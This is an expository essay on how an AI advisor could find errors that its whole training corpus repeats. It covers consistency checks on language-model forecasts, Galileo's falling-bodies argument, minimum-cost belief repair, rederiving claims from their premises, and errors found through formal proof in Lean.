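When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove the trader's profit on one check, the forecasts improved on that check but did not reliably improve on the others or become more accurate. A forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question, which gives no information about what will happen.

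*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports mixed results from a similar adjustment to a model's probabilities for factual statements. Forcing the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 100% raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2%, but forcing those of paraphrases to agree lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8%.

### Recent models still contradict themselves

Training a model to forecast better can also make it more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reinforcement learning on forecasting questions cut the small model Qwen3-8B's consistency violations by 15% on Paleka and colleagues' measure. Violations fell by 75% on the check that compares the chance of two events both happening with the chance of each, but rose by 46% on negation, the simplest check.

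In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They defined four ranges for a stock's return on the next trading day and asked for the probability of each range and of every combination of ranges. This made 14 questions for each of 100 stock-date pairs. They asked each question in a fresh session, so the model could not see its other answers.

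In one case, the model gave 40.00% and 38.33% for two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% for the combined range, when the total should have been 78.33%. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range makes a sure profit of 1.1 cents. Andrews and Sarkar keep prices fixed and limit the total stake to one dollar, so their profits are not comparable with those of Paleka and colleagues.

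A profit of 1.1 cents also means that moving each probability by no more than 1.1 percentage points could make them all consistent. The average ranged from 0.2 points for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 for Mistral Small 3.2. Even the lowest average was far more than rounding could produce, so all fifteen models contradicted themselves.

The contradictions got worse when Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes to GPT-OSS-120B's prompt, such as a comment that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The worst note increased the contradictions about tenfold.

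### Unstable answers and stable false beliefs

A violation can mean that the model's answers vary with chance, wording or context, or that the model has a stable false belief that conflicts with another of its beliefs. Only the second can expose an error that every source repeats, because a model trained on those sources should repeat the error every time.

The simplest way to detect instability is to repeat a question. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models answered the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, their probabilities drifted at first and then settled. Such drift could produce a consistency violation even if no text was wrong.

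Chance explains only a small part of the violations in the forecasting experiments. Fluri and colleagues asked exactly the same question four times, and the variation in the answers accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations on their paraphrase check. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs.

A model can give the same answer repeatedly without holding a stable belief. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock into one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost disappeared. The model had probably estimated each probability separately, and made the figures agree once it had to give them together. It had probably not learned two conflicting facts about the stock.

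An advisor looking for universal errors should therefore repeat each question, vary its wording and context, and keep only the conflicts that remain. The forecasting experiments show that consistency checks can prove a model wrong, but they provide little evidence of how often a falsehood in the corpus is the cause.

### If gravity fell with the cube of distance

Suppose every text in the corpus gave the force of gravity as falling with the cube of distance instead of the square, but the tables of planetary orbits were correct. An advisor could find the conflict by using the cube law to calculate how long Jupiter should take to orbit the Sun, then comparing the result with the tables.

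A planet of mass m moving in a circle of radius r at speed v needs an inward force of mv²/r. Under the false law, the Sun's gravity supplies a force of km/r³, where k is a constant that is the same for every planet. Setting the two equal gives

mv²/r = km/r³, so v² = k/r² and v = √k/r.

The period T is the length of the orbit divided by the speed:

T = 2πr/v = 2πr²/√k.

The period therefore grows with the square of the distance. Comparing Jupiter with Earth removes the unknown constant. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so its year should last 5.2² ≈ 27 Earth years. The tables give 11.9 Earth years. The calculation assumes circular orbits, but Jupiter's is close enough to a circle that this assumption cannot explain a gap of 15 years. With the true inverse-square law, the period grows as r^1.5, and the same calculation gives 11.9 years.

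This conflict is stable because the advisor would give both the inverse-cube law and 11.9 years for Jupiter's period every time. In the notation of Fluri and colleagues, the questions are about the law of gravity, Jupiter's distance and Jupiter's period, and Q is the equation that connects the answers.

No two of these three claims contradict each other. The false law is compatible with the distance if Jupiter's year lasts 27 Earth years, and with the period if Jupiter is closer to the Sun. The distance and the period are both true. The contradiction appears only when the advisor combines all three claims with the laws of motion. If the tables had listed periods calculated from the false law, the check would have found no contradiction.

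Making models more consistent could also hide a conflict like this one. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models directly on rules of the form "P implies Q" and penalize them when related answers disagree. In one of their examples, a model learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, and the training then teaches it to reject every statement that contradicts this. Meiji was not the last emperor, so the rule would spread a false claim just as well as a true one. A model trained this way on the inverse-cube law might start giving Jupiter's year as 27 Earth years, which would remove the evidence against the law.

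### Finding the claims that conflict

The calculation for Jupiter takes a few lines once somebody has chosen the three claims. Choosing them is much harder because there are so many possible combinations. Estimates in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) imply that English Wikipedia contains about 2.4 billion separate facts. These form roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ pairs and 2 × 10²⁷ groups of three, which is more than any system can check.

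Semnani and colleagues built CLAIRE, a system in which a language model searches Wikipedia for passages related to a given fact and checks whether any of them contradicts it. CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 of these as real contradictions, which suggests that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts conflict with another. The other 21 flags, nearly half, were probably false alarms.

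Some false alarms came from confusing two people with the same name, and others from rounded numbers or facts that were true at different times. On the test half of a harder set of facts, CLAIRE had a 75.1% chance of rating a randomly chosen contradictory fact as more suspicious than a randomly chosen consistent one, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than without it.

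Most of the contradictions that Semnani and colleagues collected were simple. More than half were conflicting numbers, often dates one year apart, and only 2.7% were logical conflicts that a reader had to infer. Indirect conflicts may be that rare, but CLAIRE would also be likely to miss them because it looks for passages that resemble the fact in question. For example, a search for passages about the law of gravity might never bring up a table of orbital periods.

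### Facts that a model learned separately

An advisor that relies on memory does not have to search documents, but it still has to bring the right facts together. Training does not do this automatically, because it does not reconcile texts that disagree, as *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) points out.

Some models easily notice when statements in the same prompt contradict each other. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), models read descriptions of where places lay on an imaginary map, and the descriptions could not all be true. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, reported the contradiction in 99% of 380 cases, while GPT-4o, which does not, reported it in 15%.

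Facts from separate training documents are harder to combine. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models on pairs of invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two facts in each pair were always in different documents. The models could recall each fact, but when they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately, they did no better than chance. They usually succeeded if they could write out their reasoning first.

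Llama 3 8B could also combine some pairs of facts without written reasoning if both were in the same training document or prompt. When one fact was invented and the model had learned the other in its original training, it answered correctly about 20% of the time. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model learns "Hay" as the answer to one question and as the subject of another, and cannot easily switch between the two roles internally. Writing the name down gives the model the answer as text it can read.

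Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same gap in small models they trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of those that required combining two. Adding training texts that combined facts about some of the people raised the second score to as much as 76% on new questions about those people, but it stayed at 1–2% for everyone else.

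This is a serious obstacle to finding universal errors. If one text had contained both the false claim and the facts that refute it, its author would probably have noticed the contradiction. The relevant facts are therefore likely to be in separate documents, the case where these models did worst.

Other experiments are more encouraging. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that models could sometimes state information that was only implied by many scattered training examples, without writing out any reasoning, and that GPT-4 did this better than GPT-3.5. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier work in which models absorbed less from sources that other training data contradicted. Training can respond to some conflicts, but a model can learn which sources are unreliable only if other sources are right, and no source is right about the subject of a universal error.

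These experiments all tested whether a model could combine compatible facts, not whether it notices that two facts it learned separately contradict each other. Noticing a contradiction is probably at least as hard, because no question identifies which facts to combine.

An advisor can avoid part of the problem by collecting each answer in a separate session and then comparing the answers in one prompt. A model that gives all the answers in one session may adjust them to agree, as GPT-OSS-120B did with its stock forecasts, and so remove the contradiction the check was meant to find.

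The advisor can also narrow the search by starting from the claim it doubts. It can work out what the inverse-cube law would imply about things people have measured, such as the length of Jupiter's year, and then look up those measurements, instead of comparing the law with billions of other facts. It still has to think of a consequence that somebody has measured, but it no longer has to find the right three claims by chance.

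## Deciding which of the conflicting claims is wrong

The calculation for Jupiter doesn't show whether the inverse-cube law, the planet's distance or its period is wrong. An advisor trained on texts that all state the law might well reject the distance or the period, though both are correct. A famous argument of Galileo's also leaves open which claim is wrong.

### Galileo's two stones

In a 1638 dialogue, Galileo attacked the view, which he attributed to Aristotle, that bodies fall at speeds proportional to their weights. Suppose someone ties a light stone to a heavy one. On this view, the light stone falls more slowly, so it should hold the heavy one back, and the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more, so it should also fall faster. Galileo concluded that heavy and light stones of the same material fall at the same speed.

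Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on Free Falling Bodies*, lays out the premises, writing S(w) for the speed of a body of weight w:

1. Heavier bodies fall faster. If w₁ > w₂, then S(w₁) > S(w₂).
2. Two joined bodies fall at a speed between their separate speeds, so S(w₁) > S(w₁ + w₂) > S(w₂).
3. Two joined bodies weigh more than either alone, so w₁ + w₂ > w₁.
4. Some bodies are heavier than others.

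Premises 1, 2 and 4 imply that the pair falls more slowly than the heavy stone, while 1, 3 and 4 imply that it falls faster. Galileo gave up premise 1, but giving up 2 or 3 would also remove the contradiction.

Schrenk shows how an Aristotelian could do so. If tying the stones makes them a single body, that body has its own natural speed, higher than the heavy stone's, and premise 2 is false. If they remain two bodies, the light one slows the heavy one, but nothing has the combined weight, and premise 3 is false. The Aristotelian then needs a rule for when two bodies become one. Galileo's text suggests one, because he says a small stone lying on a large one adds to its weight on a balance but does not press on it while both are falling. Stones joined at rest would then count as one body, and stones joined in mid-air as two.

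This rule is artificial, and an experiment would refute it, since the stones fall almost identically either way. But Galileo had promised a proof that needed no experiment. The philosopher Simon Blackburn has a version that is harder to answer, in which the rod of a falling dumbbell gets thinner until it breaks. It is hard to believe that the final break would suddenly change the speed of both ends. Schrenk agrees, but points out that such a change would not be a contradiction.

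### Heavier balls do fall faster in air

A ball falling through air speeds up until the drag equals its weight w. Drag is roughly proportional to the cross-section A times the square of the speed, so the final speed is roughly proportional to √(w/A). An iron ball with twice the radius of another has eight times the weight but only four times the cross-section.

| Falling body | Weight | Cross-section | Final speed |
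|---|---|---|---|
| Small ball | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Large ball | 8 | 4 | 1.41 |
| Both balls, tied by a long string | 9 | 5 | 1.34 |
| Both balls, melted into one | 9 | 4.33 | 1.44 |

The heavier ball falls faster, as Aristotle held. The tied pair falls at a speed between the two, as Galileo held, and the melted pair falls faster than either, as Schrenk's Aristotelian would expect. These three claims are consistent because speed depends on shape as well as weight. The false premise is that speed depends on weight alone. Nobody listed it, but it is built into the notation S(w).

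El Skaf (2018), in *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*, reports that the philosopher John Norton had found the same hidden assumption in Galileo's last step, from the contradiction to equal speeds. That step has another gap, because even if heavier bodies do not always fall faster, lighter ones might, or different pairs might behave differently. Schrenk fills this gap by rerunning the argument against "lighter bodies fall faster" and assuming that all bodies follow one rule.

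The contradiction settles little, since Galileo used the same argument to support two incompatible theories. El Skaf traces the argument to a manuscript of about 1590, where Galileo used it to support a theory that speed depends on density. On that theory, lead would fall faster than wood even without air. In 1638 he used it to support the second theory. El Skaf concludes that its purpose was only to rule out weight as a cause of differences in speed, which is why Galileo limited it to bodies of one material.

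Philosophers disagree about what justifies Galileo's resolution of the contradiction. Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, holds that once the contradiction has refuted Aristotle's theory, the mind can perceive the true law directly. Brown calls it obvious that all bodies fall at the same speed, while granting that cannon balls land before musket balls. Gendler (1998), in *Galileo and the Indispensability of Scientific Thought Experiment*, argues that imagining a particular case can justify a conclusion that a plain argument from the same information could not.

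Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, replies that a thought experiment is an argument told as a story. Someone who reaches a contradiction may drop any premise, and each choice leaves a different consistent set of beliefs. Norton doubts that imagination can reliably pick the true set, because vivid thought experiments often come in opposing pairs. For example, one ancient thought experiment concludes that the universe cannot be infinite, and another concludes that it cannot have an edge. The falling balls support Norton's doubt, because Aristotle's claim fails in a vacuum but holds for iron balls in air, and only knowledge of air resistance explains the difference.

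### Experiments leave the same choice

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a prediction in physics never follows from one hypothesis alone. It also depends on theories about the instruments and everything else in the experiment, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of these assumptions is false.

Duhem gives the example of Franz Neumann's theory about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. Otto Wiener worked out that the theory implied light and dark bands in an experiment, but he found none. The missing bands did not by themselves refute the theory, because Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light measures its average kinetic energy. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's theory is consistent with the result if brightness measures potential energy instead.

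Duhem treated Léon Foucault's more famous experiment the same way. Newton's theory of light as a stream of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem argued that this refuted Newton's system as a whole but not the idea that light consists of particles, since physicists could have built another particle theory to fit the result. Modern physics does describe light partly in terms of particles, though not the kind Newton proposed.

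According to Duhem, a physicist can be only as sure that one hypothesis in a group is wrong as that all the others are right. Programs for repairing a model's beliefs express that confidence as numbers.

### Repairing beliefs at the lowest cost

A repair program starts with a list of claims, the model's confidence in each, and the logical links between them. It then looks for the cheapest set of changes that removes every conflict. A natural price for rejecting a claim held with confidence p is its log-odds:

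cost = ln(p / (1 − p))

Rejecting a claim held at 50% carries no penalty, and the penalty rises steeply as confidence approaches 100%. If the errors are independent, the repair with the smallest total penalty also gives the most probable consistent set of beliefs, because rejecting a claim held with probability p multiplies the probability of the whole set by (1 − p)/p. Computer scientists call this kind of problem weighted MaxSAT, and standard solvers exist for it.

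*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConCoRD, a system that resolves conflicts between a language model's answers. The model proposes several answers to each question, and a second model, trained to recognise when one sentence implies or contradicts another, identifies links between answers. A solver then chooses the set of answers with the lowest total penalty, which increases when it rejects an answer the first model rated highly or ignores a link. In one example, the first model's top answer for the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia is Tbilisi. The two answers conflict, and the solver changes Afghanistan's to Kabul because that change has the smallest penalty.

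*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord et al., 2023) goes further with a system called REFLEX. It prompts a model for reasons why each possible answer might be true, then for reasons why each of those reasons might be true, and so on. It also checks whether the model accepts each statement and each step. The resulting network averages more than 350 statements per question. In one case, the model had output that both giraffes and spiders give live birth, with higher confidence for spiders, but the repair rejected the claim about spiders.

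| System | Test | Consistency before and after | Correctness before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConCoRD | BeliefBank facts, smaller model | 83.5% → 92.0% | 83.1 → 91.4 (F1) |
| ConCoRD | BeliefBank facts, larger model | 87.1% → 94.7% | 85.5 → 93.1 (F1) |
| REFLEX | EntailmentBank | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| REFLEX | OBQA | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
| REFLEX | QuaRTz | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |

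F1 combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true facts it accepts. ConCoRD also raised accuracy by 5 and 2 percentage points in two models that answer questions about pictures.

Both systems made models much more consistent, but only ConCoRD made them clearly more accurate. The tests differ, so the reason is uncertain. ConCoRD may have an advantage because it takes its links from a separately trained model, whereas REFLEX gets the statements, the confidence and the links from a single model.

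Newer systems use other methods to choose which claims to change. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) describes a method that asks a language model whether small groups of claims are consistent, finds the smallest groups that conflict, and removes at least one claim from each. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026), the system first tries to change its newest answer and withdraws earlier ones only if that fails. This keeps changes small, but it makes the outcome depend on the order of the questions. An advisor that stated the inverse-cube law first and Jupiter's period last would try changing the period first.

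### When the cheapest repair adds an error

Mitchell and colleagues designed ConCoRD so that more confident and better attested answers override less confident ones. This is sensible when the model's mistakes are scattered, but an error that every source repeats is as well attested as any claim can be.

Suppose claims A, B and C cannot all be true. A is a universal error, and B and C are true but less widely discussed.

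| Claim | In fact | Confidence | Cost of rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | False | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| B | True | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| C | True | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The easiest repair is to reject C. This removes the conflict among the advisor's beliefs, but it leaves the advisor with two errors instead of one and discards part of the evidence against A. Running the same check again would reveal neither error.

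REFLEX has made this mistake. One question asked which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The model correctly rejected river deltas, but it assigned high confidence to two false claims, that a delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water. Together these imply that deltas are a right answer, so the repair changed the correct judgement to match them. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong and attributed about 30% of the failures to false beliefs that the repair had left in place.

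Enough conflicts can outweigh high confidence in a claim. Suppose A also conflicts with other pairs of claims, each held as firmly as B and C. Keeping A then means rejecting one claim from every pair, and each rejection adds 0.85 to the total. With three pairs the total is 2.54, still less than for rejecting A, but with four it is 3.39, which is more, so A should be rejected instead. The inverse-cube law, for example, would conflict with the distances and periods of Mars, Venus and Saturn as well as Jupiter's. The values can be added only if the pairs are independent, so four entries from one faulty table should not count as four separate conflicts.

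A true belief with many consequences could also be rejected because the model wrongly rejects a few of them. To make this less likely, Mitchell and colleagues designed ConCoRD to give extra credit when a belief and its consequence are both held true. This improved its results, but it could also make ConCoRD more likely to keep a false belief if most of that belief's consequences happen to be true.

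### Counting copies as one source

The other way to keep C is to question the 0.95 confidence in A. Suppose the advisor finds that the many texts stating A all copied it from one source, and lowers its confidence to 0.6. The penalty for rejecting A is now 0.41, lower than for either alternative, so the repair correctly rejects A. Any confidence below 0.7 would have the same effect, because C would no longer have the lowest penalty.

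Such a large reduction can be reasonable. Suppose the advisor has no opinion about A until it reads one source that makes A 60% likely, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If it treats each further text as independent evidence of the same strength, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 each time. After seven texts in total, the odds are about 17 to 1, or 94%. If six of the seven copied the other one, the right figure is still 60%.

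Krestnikov's experiments with consistent false rules suggest that how often a claim appears in a language model's corpus has much the same effect as a tally like this, although the model doesn't keep one. A model's high confidence in a widely repeated claim may therefore show only that many texts agree.

An advisor needs to know where the claim came from to justify a discount. It can follow each text's references back to the earliest source and count texts with the same origin as one. If the texts give no references, a misprint or oddly precise figure that they share suggests copying. The advisor has to search the documents rather than rely on memory, because a model may remember a claim without remembering which documents stated it. Even then, it may not be able to trace every text to its origin.

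It can also count how many separate measurements support the claim. If a hundred reference books quote the same survey of a reservoir, they count as one measurement of its depth. A second survey adds much more evidence if it uses a different method, because two readings from the same miscalibrated instrument can share the same error.

It also matters which of the claims has been tested. Duhem distinguishes experiments that test a theory from experiments that apply it without trying to find out whether it is true, such as using accepted physics to light a lamp. Successful use is still some evidence for a theory, because the lamp would often fail to light if the theory were badly wrong. But a formula used in a thousand papers may never have been tested in a way that could expose a small error. Astronomers, by contrast, measure Jupiter's orbital period by observing the planet, so there is more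 reason to keep that figure than its number of mentions would suggest.

The advisor has to apply the same scrutiny to B and C. If C also rested on one weak source, and its confidence fell to 0.55, the penalty for rejecting it would be only 0.20 and the repair would again reject the wrong claim. If the advisor discounted only the claim it already suspected, it could reach whatever verdict it started with. Most true statements in textbooks are copies too, so discounting every repeated claim would cast doubt on many truths.

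### When to flag and when to correct

A correction makes a stronger claim than a flag. The flag says that A, B and C cannot all be true, which is certain if the rule linking them is right. A correction also says which of them is false. If the advisor's confidence figures are accurate and the errors independent, the probabilities after finding the conflict are:

| What is false | With A held at 0.95 | With A held at 0.60 |
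|---|---|---|
| Only C | 48.7% | 21.7% |
| Only B | 28.4% | 12.7% |
| Only A | 6.0% | 33.7% |
| Two or all three | 16.9% | 31.9% |

Even before the discount, the repair that rejects only C is slightly more likely to be wrong than right by the advisor's own figures. After the discount, the combination that is actually true is the most probable one, but its probability is still only about one in three. The cases in which A is false add up to 60%. The advisor could fairly report that A is the most doubtful of the three claims, but it has no good reason to announce that A is false and the other two are true.

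Some recent systems can report that a conflict comes from the source text itself. In *From Errors to Proofs* (2026), a language model translates a puzzle into formal constraints. When they conflict, a solver finds a minimal set that cannot all be satisfied and shows it to the model. The model can correct a constraint it has mistranslated. If the constraints all match the text, the model leaves them unchanged and the system reports that the puzzle has no solution.

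Forcing an answer out of contradictory premises can give wrong results, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a system that decides whether a conclusion follows from given statements. A repair step changed 378 of its verdicts, 52 of them wrongly. In 41 of those 52 cases, the formal premises contradicted each other, so the prover could have proved anything. It returned "true" every time because it tried to prove the conclusion before its negation. Many of the contradictions were mistakes in translating the statements into logic, so the fault may lie outside the claims themselves.

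Refusing to change a verdict in such cases would have left 138 changes on one dataset, of which 133 (96.4%) were correct. It would also have lowered overall accuracy there by 1.5 percentage points, because 27 of the baseless changes happened to match the answer key. A system that guesses can therefore score higher than one that reports the conflict if the benchmark gives credit only for right answers.

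The advisor is justified in correcting a claim when it has evidence about that claim independent of how often texts repeat it. Suppose two surveys using different methods agree on a reservoir's depth and surface area, and every published capacity goes back to one old estimate that is too large for those dimensions. The advisor can then reasonably reject the capacity. If all three figures come from the same old report, the advisor should list them, show by multiplication that they are incompatible, and recommend a new survey.

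## Rederiving a claim from its premises

An advisor can also test a claim without weighing texts against each other, by working it out again. If the premises are true and every step is sound, the result is true however many texts state something else. The procedure has five steps:

1. State the claim exactly, with its conditions and units.
2. Choose premises that do not depend on the claim.
3. Derive the result without seeing the accepted answer.
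4. Compare the two answers.
5. If they differ, find the first step at which the two derivations part.

In the corpus where every text says that gravity falls with the cube of distance, the consistency check used that law to calculate the length of Jupiter's year. Rederivation instead starts from the laws of motion and the measured orbits, and works out how the Sun's pull on each kilogram of a planet changes with distance.

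A planet that circles the Sun at distance r in a period T moves at speed v = 2πr/T, so its acceleration is v²/r = 4π²r/T². The Sun's pull per kilogram equals this acceleration. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth and takes 11.9 times as long to go round, so the pull per kilogram on Jupiter is 5.2/11.9² ≈ 1/27 of that on Earth. Since 5.2² ≈ 27 and 5.2³ ≈ 141, gravity falls with the square of the distance, not the cube.

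Choosing the premises takes the most care. A useful test is whether the premise would be the same if the claim were false. Periods that astronomers observed pass this test, but if the periods were calculated from the cube law, the derivation would give a pull of 1/141 and seem to confirm the law.

It is hard to hide the accepted answer from a language model, because the model has already learned it and may stick to a falsehood it was taught while it reasons. The advisor can at least start a fresh session that contains only the premises and describe the problem neutrally, as two unnamed bodies circling a third.

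When the answers differ, the cause may be a difference in convention. In *FORMATHEORIA*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to translate books and papers on group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, into Lean. Two of the books define the same kind of subgroup differently. One requires every member of a certain family to have a property, and the other requires at least one member to have it. The definitions are equivalent because a standard theorem implies that if one member has the property, they all do. An advisor that compared only the wording would have wrongly flagged an error.

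The first point where the two derivations differ is the one to examine, because the difference carries into every later step. If the accepted claim comes without a derivation, the advisor can only recheck its own steps.

### Which claims an argument can reach

Besides mathematics, rederivation works for calculations when the inputs are known, and for consequences of known laws when the conditions are known. It can't recover contingent facts, such as the depth of a reservoir or the year of a treaty, because they could have been different without contradiction. Many claims combine derivable and contingent parts. For example, a safe daily dose for an adult is a measured limit per kilogram multiplied by a body weight, so an advisor can redo the multiplication but not the measurement.

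Physicists rarely derive anything from the most basic laws. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, point out that a derivation can start from whatever equations a calculation uses. The result then depends on those equations being correct. Starting further back means taking less on trust but can require far more work, and an advisor will not find an error in the equations it starts from or in the assumptions behind them.

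Failing to derive a claim is much weaker evidence against it than deriving a different result, because the advisor may have missed a lemma, misread the claim or lacked the skill. A counterexample is the best result, since a single one refutes a general claim and others can often check it easily.

### How often a conflict means an error

Even a careful advisor slips, and most accepted claims are true, so its slips can outnumber the errors it finds. Suppose that 1% of accepted claims are wrong, and that rederivation conflicts with 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the true ones. Among 10,000 claims, the outcome is:

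| | Claims | Conflicts, with 5% false alarms | Conflicts, with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| True | 9,900 | 495 | 10 |
| Chance that a conflict means an error | | 14% | 89% |

In general, if b is the share of claims that are wrong, s the share of those that rederivation catches, and f the rate of false alarms, the chance that a conflict means an error is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

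Catching every wrong claim instead of 80% would raise the 14% only to 17%, while cutting false alarms to 0.1% would raise it to 89%. An advisor therefore gains more from checking its own steps than from getting better at spotting errors.

The 1% is an assumption, but there is some evidence on how common errors are. Bernstein's *Proof errors* cites a count by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who went through 51 reviews that the mathematician George Bergman had written of published papers. In exactly a third of those papers, Bergman had found an incorrect statement that the author believed. Papers reviewed by one careful mathematician are not a random sample, but if a paper makes 40 claims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 33%, which matches Lamport's count.

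False alarms add up in the same way. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per claim, an advisor that rederives 40 true claims has an 87% chance of raising at least one false alarm. At 0.1%, the chance is 4%.

Running the derivation twice and keeping only the conflicts that recur helps if the second run makes different mistakes:

| Second run | Wrong claims flagged twice | True claims flagged twice | Chance that the claim is wrong |
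|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| Repeats half of the first run's false alarms | 64 | 248 | 21% |
| Repeats the first run exactly | 80 | 495 | 14% |

The estimation study by Fortuna and Bertalanič showed that models tend to repeat their own errors, so the second run should use a different method, such as starting from other premises or writing a program to do the arithmetic. A formal proof is the most rigorous option because it almost eliminates errors of logic. The remaining false alarms come mainly from mistakes in translating the claim into formal language.

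### A stability theorem from 2006

The standard model of particle physics has one Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass. A popular extension has two. In any such theory, the potential, a formula for the energy of the fields, must have a lower bound, or the fields could release energy without limit.

In 2006, Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a theorem that states when the potential has a floor, and their paper became a standard reference. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) showed that the theorem is false. Tooby-Smith found the error while adding standard results to Physlib, a shared library of physics in Lean. The 2006 paper had seemed easy to translate and unlikely to be wrong, and Tooby-Smith knew of no published doubts about the theorem.

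The potential depends on the overall size K of the two fields and on a vector k, of length at most 1, that describes how they relate to each other:

V = K·J₂(k) + K²·J₄(k)

According to the 2006 paper, V is bounded below if and only if, for every k, either J₄(k) > 0, or J₄(k) = 0 and J₂(k) ≥ 0.

The claim holds for each k separately, which makes it plausible but does not prove it for all k together. With k fixed, V is either an upward-opening parabola in K or a straight line that does not slope down, and both have a lowest value. If J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, that value is −J₂²/(4J₄). But the lowest value can vary with k and may decrease without limit, so there may be no single lower bound that holds for every k.

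Tooby-Smith found a potential for which this happens. In terms of the two fields Φ₁ and Φ₂, it is

V = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) + ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖⁴,

which gives J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². It meets the 2006 condition. J₄ is never negative, and it is zero only when k₁ = 1. Since k has length at most 1, k₂ is then zero, and so is J₂.

To see that V has no floor, take k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0) and let the angle θ shrink. For each angle, the lowest value of V is

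−sin²θ / (4(1 − cos θ)²) = −(1 + cos θ) / (4(1 − cos θ)).

| θ | Size K at the lowest point | Lowest value of V |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1.7 | −0.75 |
| 10° | 376 | −32.7 |
| 1° | 376,000 | −3,283 |

At θ = 0, V is zero for every K, so checking that direction alone doesn't show whether V is bounded below. Near θ = 0, V takes arbitrarily low values. Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that this potential is unbounded below and satisfies the 2006 condition. The condition is therefore not sufficient for stability, though it is necessary.

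The paper also proves a correct condition. J₄ must be nonnegative for every k, and there must be a single number c ≥ 0 such that J₂² ≤ 4cJ₄ for every k where J₂ is negative. Using the same c for every k restores the common lower bound.

The error probably has little effect on later work. It concerns only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists consider only the quartic part of the potential, where the 2006 conclusions stand. Фокус's *Наукові дослідження з фізики містять помилки*, a Ukrainian news report, reports that the 2006 paper's authors agreed with the finding and that a correction will follow.

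A person found this error without extensive use of AI, and it seems nobody had corrected it before. Tooby-Smith believes it is the first non-trivial error in a physics paper to be found through formalisation, which means translating an argument into a language like Lean. Since this was one of the first physics research papers that anyone tried to formalise, Tooby-Smith worries that there are many more such errors. One case is not enough to estimate how common they are, but this one is a little more worrying because the paper chosen had looked safe.

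An advisor that rederived the theorem in ordinary prose might well have missed the error, because the natural approach is to examine one k at a time, and that leads to the false condition. In Lean, the author must state whether the floor comes before or after "for every k" and then prove that version.

### Faults in the theory of groups

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. About 100 mathematicians proved the complete list of them in some 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof, after the company's staff had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days.

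Some of the published arguments for the list of finite simple groups failed, though the list itself held up. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for one major component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A Chinese news article, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), gives the details. A 1986 proof by Walter relied on a claim that fails for a group called PSL₂(49). AI agents found this error, and 34 serious logical faults in all. Axiom's team repaired Walter's argument with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, using a new theorem that builds on work Solomon had published in 1976, ten years before Walter's proof.

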